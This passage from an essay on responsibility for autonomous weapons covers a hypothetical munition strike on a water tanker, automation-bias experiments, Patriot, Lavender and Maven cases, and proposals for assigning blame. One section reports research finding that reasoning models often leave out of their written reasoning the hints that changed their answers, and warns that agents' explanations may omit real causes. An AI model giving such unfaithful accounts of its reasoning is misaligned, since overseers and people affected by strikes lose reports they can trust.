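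The sensor data are the hardest to keep, because a munition destroys its memory when it explodes. It would have to transmit the image before then. A compressed image of 100 kilobytes takes 80 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second, but less than a second at 1 megabit a second. Jamming could block either link. The munition in the tanker case had no image link, so investigators would have only the software, the mission file and the launch log. They could report that the classifier accepted about 2 in 100 civilian trucks in tests, but not why it accepted this one.

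Engineers could learn more from a saved image. Suppose the tanker scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, and they run the same software on altered copies of the image. Blurring the tank drops the score to 0.35, blurring the cab hardly changes it, and brightening the scene to look like midday lowers it to 0.71. This is good evidence that the shape of the tank and the evening light both contributed to the strike. However, a blurred image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may have dropped partly for that reason. The experiment also cannot reveal a reason for the attack, because it tests only causes.

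### Do a machine's explanations match the causes?

Engineers could instead build a system that explains itself, but its explanations may be wrong. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had helped to cause it.

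Both models date from early 2025, and those percentages don't transfer to the classifier in the munition, which produces a score and no written reasoning. The closest equivalent for images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which ought to change the maps completely, but with some popular methods the maps hardly changed. An investigator who relied on such a map might see the outline of the tanker highlighted and learn very little about why the network had accepted it.

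The result for language models applies more directly to the agents Davidovic describes. In her example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent compares feeds from many sensors, detects a patch of blue that fits the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning. That reasoning would be easy to use in a strike report, but it might omit what actually determined the answer, such as something the agent had stored from an earlier mission. Davidovic points out that when an agent behaves unexpectedly, an observer may be unable to tell whether it has made a mistake or knows more than the observer. She also doubts that people could oversee so many steps without another AI system, whose explanations would need checking too.

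An army that used such an agent would therefore need to save the agent's memory and the instructions it sent to the sensors, and to rerun the case with individual pieces of information removed. If the army copied the agent's account into its report without these checks, it could give the driver's family a clear and sensible reason for the death that had played no part in causing it.

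## Does a human who approves each strike restore judgement?

Suppose the procurement officer in the tanker case had bought munitions with an image link, and a crew member had to approve each dive. Somebody would then judge each vehicle before a munition hit it. If the crew member's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the expected number of civilian trucks hit per search could fall from one to 0.04, as in the earlier comparison. If the crew member approved every match, the expected number would still be one, but the army could truthfully report that a human had approved each strike.

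### What is control for?

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) turned it into two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it.

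Neither condition depends on who fires the weapon. A crew member who approves everything is in the loop, but the attack would go ahead whether or not the vehicle was a water tanker, so it fails the tracking condition. A Phalanx that a crew switches on in the open sea may meet both conditions even though nobody approves each shot, because almost anything that triggers it there is a missile, and the crew knows this. The conditions are harder to apply to cases between these two because they don't specify how responsive a system has to be.

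Davidovic thinks most policy proposals are too vague about what human involvement should achieve. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she wants a classification of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. The purpose matters in the tanker case. If the aim is to protect the truck drivers, the army might do better to spend its money on the classifier. If it is dignity, somebody has to consider each attack even when this changes nothing. If it is responsibility, the army needs a person who understood enough about the attack to answer questions later.

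The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), argue that the right amount of human control depends on the weapon and its use. By default, they would have a person choose the target, perhaps from a list that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as letting a defensive weapon attack incoming projectiles unless a supervisor vetoes it. This approach allows a Phalanx to be treated differently from a munition that roams over a road for three hours. It also assumes that a person who chooses from a machine's list is exercising their own judgement, which experiments can test.

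### Do people check the machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

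In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, and guessing would have got about 50%, so they had good reason to take advice.

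In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

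| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The experimenters had reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants seem to have taken this seriously, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Making the robot look and talk like a person had only a small effect.

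These figures are alarming, but the participants couldn't check their answers, because the mark had disappeared and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. A crew member can look again at a picture of a tanker. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. They suggest that making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice might help. But most of their participants gave up an answer they had already chosen, so deliberation probably helps only if people have something to examine.

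People may also defer less to machines on moral questions than on what an image shows. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot had any moral authority. One called such a system useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a crew member who believes a machine that mistakes the tanker for a launcher won't see a moral dilemma.

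### Can volunteers stand in for trained crews?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public was a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25.

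In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. But these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates estimated by the study's statistical model were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also switched about twice as often when the source was well tested, whether it was a human or an algorithm.

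Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, but they can't show this because the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also correct 77% of the time in practice, against 52% for the civilians, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that approvers often block good attacks. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The study counts 516 rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice in total. The advice should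 have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of them.

If the crew member in the tanker case approved false matches at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the army should expect to hit about 0.08 trucks per search. At the civilians' rate, the figure would be 0.18. Both are far lower than one truck per search, but higher than the 0.04 we get by assuming independent mistakes. These figures may be optimistic, because participants answered once before they heard the advice, while somebody who approves a strike usually sees the machine's label first.

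The cadets weren't in combat either. They were earning a tiny amount of course credit, and each saw only ten aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. In the careful version of the tanker case, only about 1 match in 46 would be false, so a crew member who had approved dozens of real launchers would be poorly prepared to notice the tanker.

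### What happened with the Patriots?

Trained crews of Patriot, an American air-defence system, faced this problem in Iraq in 2003. The system tracks and classifies incoming objects and can fire automatically. It shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people.

In March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they couldn't easily compare their display with the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

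The British inquiry found that the transponder had probably failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the software, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

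In early April, Patriot systems misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order to engage. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticised the Patriots' largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack. Iraq launched few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a low error rate is dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, or when a road has fifty trucks and only two launchers on it.

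Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which the organisation contributed by defaulting to the automated settings. It is therefore misleading to blame the Tornado shootdown on the Patriot crew's own bias, since their army had taught them to trust the display. Kahn and colleagues likewise say that when personnel trust an algorithm too much because they are following procedures, the fault lies higher up.

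Crews can also go wrong by ignoring the machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, where they say the Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it. An army that simply taught its approvers to distrust software would risk more such mistakes.

### What did Lavender do in Gaza?

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

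The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the account of approvals within seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

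Nobody outside the army has been able to check the logs, so the time spent on each target, the error rate and the number of marked people the army attacked remain unverified. The problem would remain even if the later reading were correct. If commanders decided how sure the system had to be, they made the same kind of choice as the engineer who set the munition's threshold. Somebody still had to find out whether the particular man targeted was a militant.

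If the 20-second figure is accurate, checking all 37,000 names would have taken one person about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At 20 minutes per name, the work would have taken about 51 people a month of eight-hour days. A large army could find that many analysts, so the short checks would result from a staffing decision as much as from the technology.

### What did people check in Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and now runs on Palantir software. The system combines intelligence and proposes targets, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it presents a commander with options for striking them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

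Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Even if that person worked twelve hours every day, this comes to about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his own product, and others may have reviewed the targets afterwards. But reviewing each of 1,000 targets for half an hour on the day of the attack would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

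On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The missiles flew to a fixed place that people had put on a target list, so they were not autonomous weapons.

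Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials believed analysts had failed to notice or record the change. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images.

In September, Bloomberg published an account from more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, *Minab School Strike*, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Some US Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence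 errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped cut hours of work to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site.

The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and other people didn't look for it because they thought the software would. This clearly fails the tracing condition, because the staff who relied on Maven misunderstood what it could do. It also shows that approval can be useless even when somebody considers a specific building, if all they see is the same outdated database entry.

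Much of this remains unconfirmed. The sources are mostly anonymous, and the Pentagon told reporters in October that its investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Zee News notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school itself. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed the mission's report.

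One badly checked target among thousands also can't show whether Maven made the campaign more or less dangerous to civilians than older methods would have. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, but this doesn't establish that the software was the cause, because commanders can change their targets and rules at the same time as their software.

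### The approver who takes the blame

If the Pentagon punished only the last person who reviewed the Minab target, the public would have somebody to blame, because that person's name would be on the approval. But if the 2019 note was in a system that the reviewer couldn't see, and a thousand other targets were waiting, the reviewer would have had little chance of preventing the strike. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

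An army that adds a human approver may be worse off than one that openly lets the munition attack by itself. When the munition attacks by itself, everybody knows that the truck drivers' safety depends on the classifier and the search area. Once an approver is added, the engineer may accept a looser threshold and the commander may accept a busier road, because each expects the approver to catch the mistakes. If the approver then accepts almost everything, the army will hit more trucks than it would have without one, and the people who made those choices can point to the approver's signature.

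Whether the approver deserves blame depends on what they could have done. An approver who had a clear image of the tanker and a minute to look at it, but approved the dive without looking, is to blame. If the army allowed only three seconds, whoever set that limit is a better candidate for blame. The table shows what an approver would need in the tanker case.

| Condition | What it requires in the tanker case | A case where it was missing or uncertain |
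|---|---|---|
| Time | The munition can circle while the approver examines the vehicle | The Patriot crew had about a minute |
| Information | A clear image, and some evidence that doesn't come from the classifier, such as a report of traffic on the road | The 2019 note on Minab reportedly never reached the targeting database |
| Training | Practice with tankers that look like launchers, and knowledge of when the classifier fails | The Patriot crew had learned to trust the software |
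| Authority to refuse | The approver can stop a dive without asking permission or suffering for it | Nobody has published how often reviewers in Iran rejected a target |

Time is the easiest of these to provide here. The commander should expect only about three matches in three hours, so one person could spend several minutes on each. Providing that much time would be much harder if the army ran a hundred searches at once and gave them all to the same crew member.

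An army can test whether its approvers are exercising judgement by mixing recorded images of civilian trucks that the classifier wrongly accepted into the targets they review, with no live weapon attached. This is a better test than the share of targets they reject, because someone who approves 98% of matches may be careless or may be working with an excellent classifier. If an approver rejected all of fifty such images, the army could be 95% confident that he or she would approve no more than about 6% of similar ones. If the approver accepted half of them, the army would learn that his or her approval was a poor safeguard before anyone was killed.

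Authority to refuse also depends on what the munition does when nobody answers. If it dives unless the crew member objects, a distracted approver, a slow link or enemy jamming can each lead to an attack that nobody has judged. If it breaks off unless the crew member approves, the same failures let the launcher escape, and more rockets may land on the town. An army that expects jamming will be tempted to choose the first setting, and would then rely on what its commanders decided before the launch.

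## Can commanders or institutions accept responsibility in advance?

Even if no crew member approves each dive, an army can decide before the launch who will answer for the result. In the careful version of the tanker case, the commander might sign a statement acknowledging a 4% chance of hitting a civilian truck and accepting responsibility if that happens. If the weapon did hit a truck, the driver's family would know whom to question. It is less clear that the signature would make it fair to blame the commander.

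### The moral gambit

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who study the ethics of defence technology, proposed that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including effects they did not intend and could not have foreseen. Taddeo and Blanchard called this a moral gambit.

On the usual view, people are responsible for an effect only if they intended it, helped to cause it, understood what it would be and could have acted differently. The users of an unpredictable weapon could have chosen not to use it, but they may not have intended or understood what it would do. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that nobody else can fairly assign them responsibility for such effects, so the users must accept it themselves.

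People must accept the gambit voluntarily, so an army cannot order anyone to do so, and soldiers who have no say in whether to use the weapon cannot accept it. Those who accept it must know that the weapon may behave in ways nobody can predict, and they accept any later blame as a judgement on their own character. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier suggested that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding office. Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility based on rank is only nominal and may produce scapegoats.

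In *A Moral Bind?*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2023) summarises the proposed safeguards. People must be able to interpret the weapon's behaviour and assess how predictable it is, and whoever decides to use it must have this knowledge. Each use must be necessary, and its risks must be weighed against its benefits. The army also needs a way to find mistakes, assess the harm they caused and correct them, and auditors should examine both the weapon and how the army bought and used it.

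Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. This restriction is looser than it seems, because they classify a weapon by the purpose for which people use it. A weapon meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it sometimes kills. The commander in the tanker case wanted to destroy rocket launchers and might say that any deaths among their crews were a side effect. By that reasoning, the munitions that killed three people in a tanker would count as non-lethal. It is more sensible to exclude them from the gambit, since the commander knew that launchers usually have crews. The safeguards also include redress, and an army cannot replace a dead driver as it can a truck.

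### What does the signature change?

Suppose a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he then loses his job. The bank can fairly ask her for the money because she agreed to pay, but nobody thinks she did anything wrong. The commander's signature has a similar effect. Because of it, investigators can fairly demand an explanation, and perhaps the army can fairly end the commander's posting, but it doesn't show that launching the weapon was a bad decision.

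Taddeo and Blanchard want responsibility to reflect on a person's character, but two careful commanders who take the same risk deserve the same judgement, even if only one of their searches hits a tanker. The signature also adds little in the original search, because the commander and staff were already to blame for ignoring the limit on civilian vehicles.

Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the commander knew a truck might be hit and chose to go ahead. That makes the commander the right person to question, but the commander is not to blame if the risk was worth taking. The commander may still owe the family an apology and an honest account.

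People also easily underestimate how much risk they accept by signing repeatedly. A commander who orders one careful search a week has an 88% chance of at least one false match within a year. If every such mistake ended a career, the army would soon lose most of its careful commanders, and the officers most willing to sign might then be those who thought least about the risk.

### Would an army enforce it?

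Chomanski imagines Jay, a senior officer who accepts the gambit and whose weapon then causes serious damage. Chomanski argues that if Jay is morally responsible, he should face some adverse consequence, not necessarily a legal punishment, unless there are excellent reasons against it. Chomanski doubts that Jay would face any. After the Kabul strike, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, left the decision about discipline to two senior commanders, then approved their recommendation to punish nobody.

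Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which found that American military investigations relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and that commanders decided whether to prosecute, even when their own conduct might be in question. Chomanski doesn't expect outsiders to compensate for this, because voters and politicians know little about military operations and in 2010 only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time.

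This evidence is mostly American, and some of it is out of date. In 2021 Congress voted to let independent military prosecutors decide charges for some serious offences, including murder and manslaughter. But that change would not help much in the tanker case, where the most likely charge is dereliction of duty. The army does sometimes act, as it did after Kunduz, when sixteen people faced consequences. Chomanski's worry is strongest for mistakes that get no publicity, and a non-lethal weapon that wrecks somebody's truck would probably get very little.

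He sees the opposite danger if the safeguards worked. An officer who must accept responsibility for launching a weapon, but not for holding it back, has a reason to wait. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe a similar problem. They say its officials get the blame when a drug they approved harms patients, but not when patients die waiting for a drug. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team's leader recalled that his supervisor agreed the evidence was good but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

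Chomanski's military example is weaker. In 1995 UN peacekeepers near Srebrenica did not stop Bosnian Serb forces from killing about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. The peacekeepers' mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence, so the mandate, rather than fear of blame, may explain their inaction. But two international lawyers found that even after the UN broadened such mandates, peacekeepers rarely used force to protect civilians and feared penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

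The same incentive could lead to more civilian deaths in the tanker case. In the earlier fewer-errors test, a crew would mistakenly attack two trucks on average and the munitions one. Suppose commanders who sign for the munitions face discipline for half of the munitions' mistakes but only a tenth of a crew's. They should expect 0.5 disciplinary cases per search with the munitions and 0.2 with the crew. Commanders who put their careers first will choose the crew, and three more civilians will die on average.

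An army could reduce this problem by making commanders answer for the choice between using the munitions, using a crew and not attacking, so that a commander who refuses the munitions also has to give reasons. Lukas Filler argues in his 2026 chapter for DKI APCSS that commanders who choose a less discriminating method to keep their own hands clean are accepting avoidable harm.

### What officers already accept

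When they take command, officers already accept responsibility for things they can't control. Filler cites US Navy Regulations, which make captains responsible for their ships even when the captains are not present. If a ship has a negligent collision while its captain is asleep, the navy can remove the captain from command. Filler applies this principle to autonomous weapons, arguing that commanders may delegate the execution of an attack but not responsibility for it. In his view, they exercise their judgement mainly when they set the weapon's limits and authorise its use. He adds that commanders who can't explain when a weapon is reliable have not earned the authority to launch it.

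Filler gives two reasons for removing the sleeping captain, and they lead to different results for the tanker. The first is that command and responsibility are inseparable, which would justify removing even the careful commander. The second is that the captain failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. This would not justify removing the careful commander, who has no equivalent fault.

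Two naval collisions in 2017 show that such a system can hold people responsible for events they were far from. In June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship while its captain was in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The navy removed the captain. After another destroyer's collision killed ten sailors that August, it also removed the admiral in charge of the fleet. Prosecutors charged the Fitzgerald's captain with negligent homicide but later dropped the case. However, the dead in these cases were the navy's own sailors, and nobody lost a post over the Afghan civilians killed in Kabul. A rule that commanders answer for everything does little for the driver's family if their superiors enforce it mainly for losses on their own side.

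Filler blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. In the tanker case, these include whether to keep records and whether to investigate. Good logs would not be enough because, as Filler points out, being able to trace a decision does not make anyone answer for it. His claim is convincing about accountability, but it doesn't show that somebody always deserves blame.

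### Dividing up the consequences

A captain's responsibility covers only the ship, but several of the decisions behind the tanker strike were made outside the commander's unit. Patrick Taylor Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, would spread the consequences across everyone who made those decisions. He thinks that, under the right conditions, people are responsible for what a fair institution assigns to them, so it is a mistake to work out each person's moral responsibility first and then design institutions to match.

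Smith gives three reasons for starting with the institution. First, it can be unfair to expect individuals to prevent every mistake. In his example, a drone clearing a room uses radar and laser measurements to decide in a split second that somebody inside is a combatant, and its commander can't process the data in time to intervene. Second, institutions shape what soldiers can see and do through the equipment they provide and the habits they teach. Third, some values depend on institutions, because a civilian whose safety depends on one soldier's good character has no reliable protection from other soldiers.

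Smith then separates criminal liability, civil liability, career damage and public disapproval, so that different people can bear different consequences. The company might compensate the victims, for example, while the commander loses a chance of promotion. To divide these consequences fairly, he borrows a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules without knowing which position they will hold. Because they might be young lieutenants, they would reject a system that punished only lieutenants, and because they might be executives or generals, they would also reject one that let lieutenants do whatever they liked.

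Spreading the consequences between the commander and the engineer can also save lives, because it gives both a reason to be careful. Halving the search area and choosing the stricter threshold would together cut the expected number of false matches in the original search from 1 to 0.25. Smith describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and, indirectly, to influence what equipment the forces buy. These simulations contain no civilians, so nobody using them can notice that a tactic would kill some.

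The truck driver is missing from Smith's thought experiment too. Smith wants to balance the claims of stakeholders within the defence system, and the driver is outside it. People who thought they might turn out to be the driver would probably insist on a public explanation and on compensation that didn't depend on proving fault. Smith could include them without changing his theory, since he already says civilians' rights need protection from soldiers' power.

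The method also suits some consequences better than others. People might agree to a rule that denies unlucky officers a promotion in return for safer weapons. It is hard to see why anyone who might be the careful commander would agree to go to prison for a reasonable decision. In the United States, contractors' legal immunities would often prevent the company from paying.

### Acting together

In Smith's theory people acquire responsibility through rules, whereas the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) starts with what they do together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts examine drone images and confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does a different job, but they share an aim that none could achieve alone. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.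 In his view, the group has no responsibility beyond that of its members.

In the tanker case, the commander, staff and launch crew shared the aim of destroying launchers. The data labeller may never have heard of the search, so is harder to call a participant. Miller does assign designers and manufacturers a share of the responsibility if they knew the weapon was unpredictable. He concludes that there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, because leaders who knew or should have known about the danger are responsible for the harm.

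But Miller also says that being responsible is different from deserving blame. In the careful version, the commander and crew could therefore be jointly responsible for three deaths without deserving blame. The family would have people to question, but a responsibility gap may remain.

Miller's more useful idea for the tanker case is that institutions can create new responsibilities by designing new jobs. The army could require a named officer to compare the legal reviewer's limit with the traffic on the road, and give that officer the power to stop a launch. If the officer then failed to check the next road, the officer would be to blame, because the army had made checking part of the job.

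This approach needs people who can act on their duties, which is why Miller rejects weapons that nobody can override after activation. He prefers weapons that need a person's approval, and his conditions for those that attack unless a person intervenes depend on the situation:

| Situation | What the supervisor must be able to do | Miller's view |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough time to consider each target | Make an informed decision about whether to stop each attack | Acceptable in principle |
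| Too many attackers arrive for anyone to consider each one | Stop the whole defence, before it starts or while it continues | May be justified, depending on the danger |
| One attacker is approaching, with civilians nearby and no time for a reliable judgement | Physically stop the weapon, although probably without good grounds | A harder dilemma, which may be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill very many people |

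To illustrate the second situation, Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, imagines a warship under attack by a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby. An operator who can see that the aircraft belong to an ally but fails to stop the weapon is responsible for the result. The operator doesn't have to judge each aircraft separately.

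The munitions in the tanker case fit none of these situations if the crew can't call them back. An abort button alone would not help a crew that has no image. Miller would therefore reject even the careful search, although he thinks its commander could be held responsible for the deaths. Adding an image link and a delay before each dive would make the munitions fit his first situation. Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override, but armies that expect jamming have an obvious reason to do so. His position would require them to give up some attacks.

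### Putting the deaths on somebody's account

Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, thinks something more is needed when everyone who took part has given an explanation and nobody has been found at fault. She begins with the demand, found in many religions and legal traditions, that people answer to other people for killing. In the tanker case, the commander could explain the search, which she calls agent accountability. Engineers and lawyers could justify the weapon to a court or other authority, which she calls forensic accountability. Governments owe one another and their citizens the rules and oversight that make such inquiries possible, which she calls political accountability.

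Reed thinks all three can fail with autonomous weapons, so she proposes a fourth, imputed accountability. Imputing an act to people or organisations means treating it as theirs even if they didn't carry it out. For example, a tribunal might impute the strike on the tanker to the defence ministry that bought munitions without an image link.

Reed's approach would avoid a search for the one person who caused the classifier's mistake. But Reed doesn't give a rule for choosing who should be held responsible, and without one a government could impute the strike to the launch crew as easily as to the minister. Something else has to link the person to the death, such as a duty they neglected or an office they accepted. Reed also acknowledges that a credible international mechanism would not be easy to create.

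The proposals differ most in whom the responsible people would have to face. The table applies each proposal to the tanker strike. Some entries are inferences because the proposals don't specify them.

| Proposal | Who answers | To whom | For what | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral gambit | Whoever voluntarily accepted responsibility | The army's auditors and his or her own conscience | Everything the munitions do | Blame, and redress for the victims |
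| Filler | Mainly the commander | Superiors | Authorising the search and setting its limits | Possible removal from command |
| Smith | Commander, company, officials and political leaders | Courts, superiors and the public | The share that fair rules assign to each | Payment, a damaged career, prosecution or public disapproval |
| Miller | Those who acted together, and perhaps their unit | The armed forces or a court | Their own part and, jointly, the deaths | Discipline, payment or graded punishment |
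| Reed | The person or organisation to whom a tribunal imputes the strike | A tribunal that states have yet to create | Breaches that others may have committed | Left open |

None of these arrangements guarantees the driver's family a role in questioning the commander. Auditors and superiors can question the commander in private, and the family may never learn what the commander said. Any of these arrangements would be better if the family could put questions to the inquiry and read its findings.

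### Can we blame the army without excusing its members?

After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal said that international crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". It wanted to stop officials from hiding behind the state. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit nevertheless think an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces a moral choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. An army seems to meet all three conditions. In the original search, one office knew the reviewer's limit and another could have counted the trucks, so the army could have combined the two facts even if no one person had both.

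An institution's fault excuses its members only to the extent that it deprived them of the knowledge, time or authority they needed. Suppose the launch form had a box for the number of civilian vehicles and the staff left it blank. They are to blame, and the army may be too if it routinely accepted blank boxes. Now suppose the reviewer's limit was in a file that the army never sent them. They have a good excuse for not knowing the limit, but not for ignoring fifty trucks on the road.

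Miller would go further and sometimes make a military unit criminally liable. He would define the unit as the members who were jointly at fault, perhaps including those who failed to stop or report the others, and would punish commanders more than their subordinates. Since the unit is guilty only if its members are, they can't excuse themselves by blaming the unit. But this also means that nobody could be punished in the careful version, where no member is at fault.

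But holding an institution to account doesn't always require guilt. After the careful search, a government could compensate the family and forbid its army to use the munitions in evening light until engineers had retested them. This would put the burden on the people who could prevent a second strike. A fine would do less, because taxpayers would pay it and the officers who chose the munitions might not notice.

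### How much of this is already military practice?

The moral gambit and the schemes of Smith, Miller and Reed are proposals for reform, not descriptions of how an armed force works. Filler's chapter gives his own views, not American policy, but the rule he builds on is already in force in the US Navy. In 2020 the US Defense Department also adopted a principle that its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. That principle overlaps with all five proposals, but it doesn't provide for officers to accept responsibility voluntarily, as the gambit does, or specify how to divide the consequences, as Smith wants.

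The Article 36 weapons review has the firmest legal basis of any part of Reed's scheme, because states that have joined Additional Protocol I are already required to do it. But Reed cites research by the lawyer Natalia Jevglevskaja, who found that most states had no system for doing such reviews. In a state without one, no legal reviewer would set a limit on civilian vehicles, so the commander in the tanker case would have no limit to ignore.

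## What have states agreed to require?

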